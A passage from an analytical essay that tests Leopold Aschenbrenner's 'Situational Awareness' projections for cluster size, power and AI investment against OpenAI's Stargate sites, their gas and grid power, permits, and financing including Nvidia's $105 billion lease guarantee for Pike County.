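| Facility power per H100-equivalent | 1,000 W | ~550 W | ~480 W |

New Mexico's 1.75 gigawatts of IT power are under a fifth of Aschenbrenner's 10 gigawatts, but its facility power, the fairer comparison, is about a quarter. The campus has half the computing capacity because each H100-equivalent needs less than half the power he assumed:

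0.245 × (1,000 W ÷ 480 W) ≈ 0.51.

Aschenbrenner's growth formula passes 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, so the campus would be about a year behind his projection in computing capacity. It would be a year and a half behind in power.

This arithmetic depends on chips that OpenAI has not yet installed. For New Mexico, Epoch AI estimated computing capacity from the site's power and the trend in chip efficiency rather than from a chip count, so the efficiency gain is already built into the projection. Shackelford is a better check because Epoch AI names the chips there, two versions of Nvidia's Rubin. Its figures are about 450 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent for the first five buildings and about 340 for the last five, compared with about 810 for Abilene's Blackwell chips.

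Aschenbrenner expected companies to use efficiency gains to get more computing rather than to save power. If they did, the largest site of 2028 would have 10 gigawatts and about 20 million H100-equivalents. The actual plans fall short of both figures, and in New Mexico efficiency makes up for only part of the missing power. OpenAI signed the Pike County lease when it could already expect more efficient chips, so the shortfall doesn't mean that better chips have reduced its need for power. It seems to want all the power it can get, as Aschenbrenner expected, but to be unable to get 10 gigawatts in one place by 2028.

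Other companies don't appear able to either. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's November ranking is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with 2.26 gigawatts of IT power in 2028. If it were as efficient as the New Mexico site, it would hold about 6.6 million H100-equivalents. The largest site would need about 11 million by August of that year for the size record to keep doubling every seven months. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, developers have typically taken two to two and a half years from clearing land to the first gigawatt. A 10-gigawatt site planned for August 2028 should therefore have been under construction by mid-2026, and Epoch AI tracks none of that size.

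### Adding the sites together

For the program as a whole, Epoch AI's April count of seven American sites, including Abilene, came to over 9 gigawatts of facility power by 2029. It put their computing capacity at about 20 million H100-equivalents, as much as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, although its figures for the individual sites add up to about 18 million. On these figures, the program would have roughly the power Aschenbrenner projected for 2028 and nearly twice the computing capacity, which is the result he expected from better chips. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US* described the September 2025 plan as 10 gigawatts by the end of 2028, which matched Aschenbrenner's date as well.

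Adding up sites is the right way to measure how much electricity OpenAI will use or how many chips it will have, but the total is a fair measure of one training cluster only if a single run can use all the sites. In the usual method, each site trains a copy of the model on a different share of the data, and the sites combine their updates before the next step. Distance alone is a minor obstacle, because a signal takes about a tenth of a millisecond to travel through optical fiber from Abilene to Shackelford and about 10 milliseconds from Texas to Michigan, while a training step for a large model can last seconds. The capacity of the links between sites is a harder problem, because the updates can be as large as the model itself.

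Companies have already split training runs between sites on a smaller scale. Google's technical report on Gemini (2023) describes training the largest version across several data centers, and OpenAI has described doing the same for GPT-4.5. Abilene and Shackelford are the obvious pair for a larger attempt. Together they would have 3.2 gigawatts of facility power and 4.6 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as the New Mexico site. But this does not show that OpenAI will connect seven sites in five states for one training run, and Epoch AI cautions that even the buildings of one data center "may or may not be networked together."

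The site plans don't show whether OpenAI intends a giant training run. Several sites of 1 or 2 gigawatts suit a company that mainly needs to answer users' requests and run many smaller experiments, but a company that wanted a 10-gigawatt run and could find only 2 gigawatts at a time would build much the same sites. SoftBank will own the chips at two of the sites and Oracle at the others, which also makes one shared cluster less likely. Pike County is some evidence that OpenAI does want a giant run, since it chose to put 8 gigawatts there and gave "frontier training" as one of its reasons, alongside demand for its products. A training run that demonstrably spanned two campuses would be much better evidence than the site plans.

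### Power, gas and permission

Aschenbrenner thought American natural gas could relieve the shortage of power. By his calculation, the shale fields around Pennsylvania alone produced enough gas to generate nearly 150 gigawatts. He saw regulation and climate commitments as the obstacles.

Aschenbrenner was right about the gas supply. The New Mexico pipeline would carry about 0.4% of the gas produced in the 48 contiguous states, according to The Next Web (2026). At that rate, a 10-gigawatt cluster would need 1.6% and a 100-gigawatt cluster about 16%, so supply should not limit anything planned for 2028. Cost is not the main problem either. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for one gigawatt of off-grid IT capacity costs around $5 billion, a small part of the cost of the data center.

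Generating equipment is scarcer than the gas itself. Holbrook and colleagues report that turbine makers have no free delivery slots until after 2030, partly because data centers compete with utilities for them. Developers have turned to smaller piston engines, as at Shackelford, and to fuel cells. SemiAnalysis counts 75 gigawatts of firm orders for generating equipment at AI sites, including about 20 gigawatts placed in the second quarter of 2026. It expected such equipment to power only about 3 gigawatts of US IT capacity by the end of 2026.

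Permits matter much more in some states than in others. In Texas a company building a pipeline deals mainly with one state commission, whereas Project Jupiter's pipeline needs federal approval and a route past a hostile land office. But permits are not always easy to get in Texas. Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on data center permits in September 2026, and regulators resumed issuing them in November, after he had lost his bid for reelection (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). The pause was incomplete, since two advocacy groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*). Thomas saw no new permits for data center gas plants for almost two months. Even so, Shackelford got its permit almost four weeks before the date regulators had estimated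 before the pause.

Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19, has promised a longer pause. Thomas notes that she has also said she can't stop data centers that already have permits, which protects Shackelford's gas plant. Data centers in Texas now hold permits for about 26 gigawatts of on-site gas, but only about 3 gigawatts were operating or under construction in mid-November. Most of these projects evidently lack a customer, money or equipment.

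Local opposition has changed plans more than it has stopped them. It helped push Project Jupiter from turbines to fuel cells. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and residents have fought the Michigan site. Grid power could avoid the fights over gas plants, and it may not be slower. The grid-powered sites at Port Washington and Saline Township started later than Shackelford, but Epoch AI expects all three to finish in the same quarter of 2028, though the grid sites are smaller and the dates are rough. So power does look like the main constraint, as Aschenbrenner said. Gas is workable in Texas, but in New Mexico a pipeline of less than 18 miles has delayed one of the largest data centers in the world.

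### The cluster in Abu Dhabi

Aschenbrenner wanted the clusters in the United States or close democratic allies. He warned specifically against building them in Gulf dictatorships, where a government could steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or seize the data center itself. OpenAI went against that advice in May 2025 when it announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 would build inside a campus meant to grow to 5 gigawatts. The American sites have about nine times as much power planned as this cluster, but even a modest site can hold a complete copy of a model. Whether the project creates the danger he described therefore depends on which models OpenAI runs there and who controls the hardware, even if OpenAI never trains a model in Abu Dhabi. At its full 5 gigawatts, the campus would have twice the power of the largest Stargate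 site due in the United States by 2028.

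## The $500 billion and the projected growth of AI spending

Aschenbrenner's projection for AI spending has held up better than his projection for the largest site of 2028. Four American technology companies together expect to spend more in 2026 than he projected for the whole world. Stargate's finances are less solid: the $500 billion was what it intended to spend rather than money already set aside, and by late 2026 its only completed site accounted for about $31 billion.

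### World AI investment

Besides its table of clusters, *Situational Awareness* has a table of yearly global investment in AI. The last column compares AI chips with the 2024 output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips.

| Year | World AI investment | AI chips shipped, in H100-equivalents | Share of US electricity | Share of TSMC's leading-edge output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
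| 2024 | ~$150 billion | ~5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| ~2026 | ~$500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | ~25% |
| ~2028 | ~$2 trillion | ~100 million | 20% | ~100% |
| ~2030 | ~$8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | four times 2024 capacity |

Aschenbrenner based his 2024 estimate on Nvidia's data center sales, which were approaching $100 billion a year, and reasoned that nearly half of data center spending goes to things other than chips. He then assumed that total investment would roughly double each year, while the largest cluster would triple each year. At that rate, annual investment reaches $1 trillion in 2027, or about 3% of American GDP. Spending on the Manhattan Project and on the Apollo program each peaked at 0.4% of GDP.

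Stargate's $500 billion over four years averages $125 billion a year. That is a quarter of the world AI investment Aschenbrenner projects for 2026 and 6% of what he projects for 2028. His table implies roughly $3.8 trillion for 2025 to 2028, and Stargate would supply 13% of that. World investment could therefore fall far short of his projection even if Stargate succeeded completely, or match it even if Stargate failed.

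The spending of the largest technology companies is a better test. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Fitzgerald's growth rates imply that they spent about $114 billion in the same quarter of 2025 and about $250 billion in all of 2024. Some of the money goes to warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. But AI spending in 2026 would be below $500 billion only if spending unrelated to AI exceeded $220 billion, which is nearly as much as the four companies spent on everything in 2024.

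Aschenbrenner's method gives a similar estimate, and both estimates put 2026 investment above the table's figure. Nvidia (2026) reported data center revenue of $89 billion for the three months to July, a yearly rate of $356 billion. If Nvidia receives 50 to 60% of what a data center costs, investment was running at about $590 billion to $710 billion a year. That range includes smaller cloud companies, which Fitzgerald's four-company total omits, but excludes data centers that use Google's and Amazon's own chips.

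In August, Nvidia forecast that its sales would rise 70% in the fiscal year that roughly matches calendar 2027 (Estrada, 2026). The four companies would need to raise their spending by only about 37% that year to reach $1 trillion on their own. As a chip seller, Nvidia has reasons to be optimistic, but it has also committed its own money, raising its supply and capacity commitments from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter. Reaching $2 trillion in 2028 would take growth of about 65% in each of the next two years.

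Forecasts for the end of the decade are much further apart. McKinsey expects AI to require $6.7 trillion of capital expenditure worldwide by 2030, according to Fortune (2026). Aschenbrenner projects $8 trillion in 2030 alone.

### How much of the $500 billion exists

In September 2025, Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate* put the program at nearly 7 gigawatts and over $400 billion. These figures were for planned sites, most of which had no working computers. OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it had 10 gigawatts under contract, but this does not show that anyone had raised or spent $500 billion.

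By then, OpenAI's commitments extended well beyond Stargate. The investor Tunguz counted $1.15 trillion of hardware and cloud commitments for 2025 to 2035. In February 2026 the company was aiming to spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030, according to The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026). Tunguz's total covers five more years, so the lower figure may not have been a cut. By July, new cloud deals had raised the projection to $750 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Quartz (2026).

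The contracts behind OpenAI's projected cloud spending include one with Oracle for 6 gigawatts, one with Amazon's cloud business for $138 billion over eight years, and one with Microsoft's for $250 billion, according to fbroker.kz's *Расходы OpenAI на облачные услуги могут достичь к 2030 году $750 млрд* (2026). The Amazon contract was worth $38 billion when OpenAI signed it in November 2025.

Adding the $750 billion to Stargate's $500 billion would count much of the money twice. Oracle pays to equip Abilene, and OpenAI's payments to Oracle have to cover that cost plus interest and profit.

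| Stage | Amount | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | $500 billion over four years | The January 2025 announcement |
| Site plans | Over $400 billion, nearly 7 GW | Expected cost in September 2025 |
| Contracts | Over 10 GW | Capacity OpenAI had secured by April 2026 |
| Financing | $15 billion | The joint venture for Abilene's buildings |
| Completed capacity | ~$31 billion | Epoch AI's estimate for all of Abilene |

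At an even pace, the partners would have spent about $235 billion by December 2026. Abilene's cost is an eighth of that. Work at the other sites and chip orders add to Abilene's cost, but the companies have not published a total. Spending should come late, because chips are the largest cost and are installed last. Still, most of the $500 billion would have to be spent in the second half of the four years.

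### Who pays

The Stargate company announced at the White House has had little to do with the construction so far. In mid-2025, it had reportedly signed no data center contracts and had cut its plans for that year to one small site, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. Oracle and OpenAI were building the Abilene site outside the venture and without SoftBank. A year later, the partnerships differed from campus to campus, as 李 reports in *云支出目标狂飙至7500亿美元*, and OpenAI was doing more of the design itself. In Georgia, it arranged 3.2 gigawatts of power for a new campus before it had found partners to help finance the buildings.

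MGX's contribution is the hardest to trace. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) still listed the Abu Dhabi investor as a participant in July 2026, but MGX neither develops any of the American sites nor owns the chips there.

Oracle leases the buildings and owns the chips at the sites it leads, so it bears much of the cost. Nvidia estimates that each gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion, so Oracle, its landlords and their lenders would have to invest $300 billion to $360 billion for 6 gigawatts. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would be left with the chips and the leases.

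SoftBank participates largely through its subsidiary SB Energy, the landlord in Pike County. OpenAI and Nvidia have also invested in SB Energy, so OpenAI will pay rent to a company it partly owns. When the parties signed in August 2026, they had not settled how to finance the campus. Rooprai and Bautzer, in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, reported that equity would come first, possibly from a stock market listing of SB Energy and from SoftBank directly, followed by loans and perhaps bonds. Japan is due to provide $33.3 billion toward the power plants under a trade agreement with the United States, according to Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026).

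### Nvidia's guarantee for Pike County

Lenders to a data center need confidence that the tenant will pay for decades, and OpenAI does not have the credit rating to give it. Nvidia therefore agreed to cover part of the loss if OpenAI defaults, up to $105 billion. The guarantee applies to about 4.25 of the campus's 8 gigawatts, and Nvidia may extend it to the rest. Its quarterly filing and StorageReview's *NVIDIA, OpenAI, and SB Energy Detail the 8 IT-GW PORTS-Pike Technology Campus* describe how it works:

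1. SB Energy completes one of nine phases and the lease for that phase begins. Only then does the guarantee for it take effect, which Nvidia expects to happen first in 2028. Until then Nvidia owes nothing under it, even if construction fails.
2. OpenAI pays rent. Nvidia's possible liability for that phase shrinks over the 20 years.
3. OpenAI misses required lease payments, or becomes insolvent and defaults on the lease. Either event triggers the guarantee.
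4. Nvidia chooses how to respond. It can become the tenant itself, have SB Energy look for a new one, seek a buyer or allow the lease to lapse. It can also put off the decision for up to a year if it pays some of the project's costs in the meantime.
5. If a new lease or a sale brings in less than a guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia pays the difference. Its payments for all the phases together cannot exceed $105 billion.
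6. OpenAI must repay Nvidia, although an insolvent company might be unable to.

The guarantee ends after 20 years, or sooner if OpenAI ends the lease or obtains a satisfactory credit rating. The minimum value covers data center construction, power and transmission, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*. It does not cover the chips, which cost more than everything else. Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue each time OpenAI fills the 4.25 gigawatts with a new generation of Nvidia systems, according to the company's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*.

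The $105 billion is a limit on a possible loss, so none of it counts as money invested in Stargate. Nvidia's investment in SB Energy is $1.5 billion. In return for taking on that risk and making the investment, Nvidia becomes the campus's exclusive chip supplier, with limited exceptions.

### The price of a gigawatt

Published prices for data centers vary widely, partly because some leave out the chips.

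| | Cost | Power | Cost per gigawatt | Includes chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster | $1 trillion | 100 GW | $10 billion | Yes |
| Stargate as a whole | $500 billion | 10 GW | $50 billion | Presumably |
| Abilene | $31.2 billion | 0.82 GW IT | $38 billion | Yes |
| Pike County, at Nvidia's rate | $400–480 billion | 8 GW IT | $50–60 billion | Yes |
| Shackelford County | $25 billion | 1.4 GW IT | $18 billion | Probably not |
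| Georgia | Over $30 billion | 3.2 GW | Over $9 billion | Probably not |

*OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) is the source for Nvidia's rate. *OpenAI's giant Ohio AI project could exceed $500 billion in investments* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a slightly higher total for Pike County. The Georgia price is close to what Crusoe's chief executive called typical for a building without chips. Abilene's cost falls to $26 billion per gigawatt when measured by facility power, which is the fairer comparison with Aschenbrenner. That is still more than twice his figure for 2030.

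At Stargate's price, his last waypoint doesn't add up:

$1 trillion ÷ $50 billion per GW = 20 GW

100 GW × $50 billion per GW = $5 trillion

A single $5 trillion cluster would take more than 60% of the world investment Aschenbrenner projected for 2030, so his 100 gigawatts look less plausible than his trillion dollars. His projected number of chips might still be reached. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for the New Mexico campus, 20 gigawatts would support about 42 million H100-equivalents, and his table lists 100 million. To reach 100 million, chips would need to do 2.4 times as much work per watt. Epoch AI expects an improvement of that size between the chips at Abilene and those in the last Shackelford buildings, two years later.

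If chip makers repeat that gain by 2030 and the price of a gigawatt stays at $50 billion, a trillion dollars would buy roughly the cluster Aschenbrenner described, with a fifth of the power. It would use about 4% of US electricity instead of more than 20%. The price assumption is doubtful, because better chips have so far made each gigawatt more expensive. Of the figures in his table, power would therefore fall short of his projection first, and the number of chips would probably fall somewhat short too.

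### Whether revenue keeps pace

Aschenbrenner thought companies would keep investing only if they expected returns. His milestone was a large technology company earning $100 billion a year from AI. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate had doubled in six months to $2 billion by February 2024. He extended that trend to reach $10 billion around the start of 2025 and $100 billion around mid-2026. To show this was possible, he noted that Microsoft Office had about 350 million paid subscribers. If a third of them paid $100 a month for AI, Microsoft would earn $140 billion a year.

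OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025, according to The Manila Times, while Aschenbrenner's trend would have given it about $22 billion. With that revenue, it was very unlikely to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. Its spending plans still assume much more growth. Spending $750 billion over 2026 to 2030 would average $150 billion a year, more than 11 times its 2025 revenue.

Nvidia's sales easily passed $100 billion a year, but they cannot meet Aschenbrenner's condition, because they are the investment that other companies' revenue has to justify. Amazon and Google come closer to what he meant. Fortune reported that their shares rose in April 2026 on strong cloud growth, while Meta's fell sharply as investors focused on its spending. Even cloud revenue is an imperfect measure, because some of it comes from OpenAI and other AI developers, which pay part of their bills with investors'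 money.

A missed milestone would not by itself disprove the projections in Aschenbrenner's investment table. He expected spending to run ahead of revenue as long as each round of investment paid off, and companies like Amazon and Google can fund a lot of spending from their other businesses. OpenAI has no such business, so slow revenue growth threatens Stargate more than it weakens his projections.

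### The dispute over the money

Within a day of the January 2025 announcement, Elon Musk wrote on X that the partners did not have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and was suing OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Musk was wrong and invited him to visit the site in Abilene.

Musk seems to have been right about the new company. It promised to deploy $100 billion immediately but had signed nothing six months later. But the Abilene campus went up with money from Oracle, Crusoe and their investors. The partners financed one site at a time with leases and loans instead of the large fund they had announced.

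By 2026 the doubts were about whether OpenAI could keep paying for what it had ordered. An analysis by Data Center Knowledge, relayed by ServerNews, listed financing, disputes between partners and uncertain future demand among the project's risks. It also quoted Synergy Research Group, which saw no fundamental problem with Stargate because other companies already build gigawatt campuses, but thought the project needed investors who could wait for their returns. According to OODA Loop (2026), cloud spending caused tension between Altman and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar.

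Critics also call the financing circular because Nvidia supports customers who then buy its chips. Hong writes that Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day in July when news broke that it might guarantee as much as $250 billion for Pike County. The final guarantee was less than half that. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denies that the deal is circular, and the company argues that OpenAI will pay the rent and that another tenant could use the site if OpenAI didn't. Yet Nvidia concedes much of the critics' point by acknowledging that AI developers are growing faster than their credit can support and often cannot get such financing alone.

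The strength of Nvidia's argument depends on why OpenAI would default. If OpenAI lost customers to a competitor, that competitor would probably want the buildings, much as Microsoft took over the Abilene expansion within weeks. But if demand for AI fell everywhere, new tenants would be scarce and Nvidia's own sales would drop just as its guarantee came due. Universal Asset Owners similarly argues that the guarantee protects lenders from OpenAI's failure by tying them to Nvidia, whose income depends on the same AI boom.
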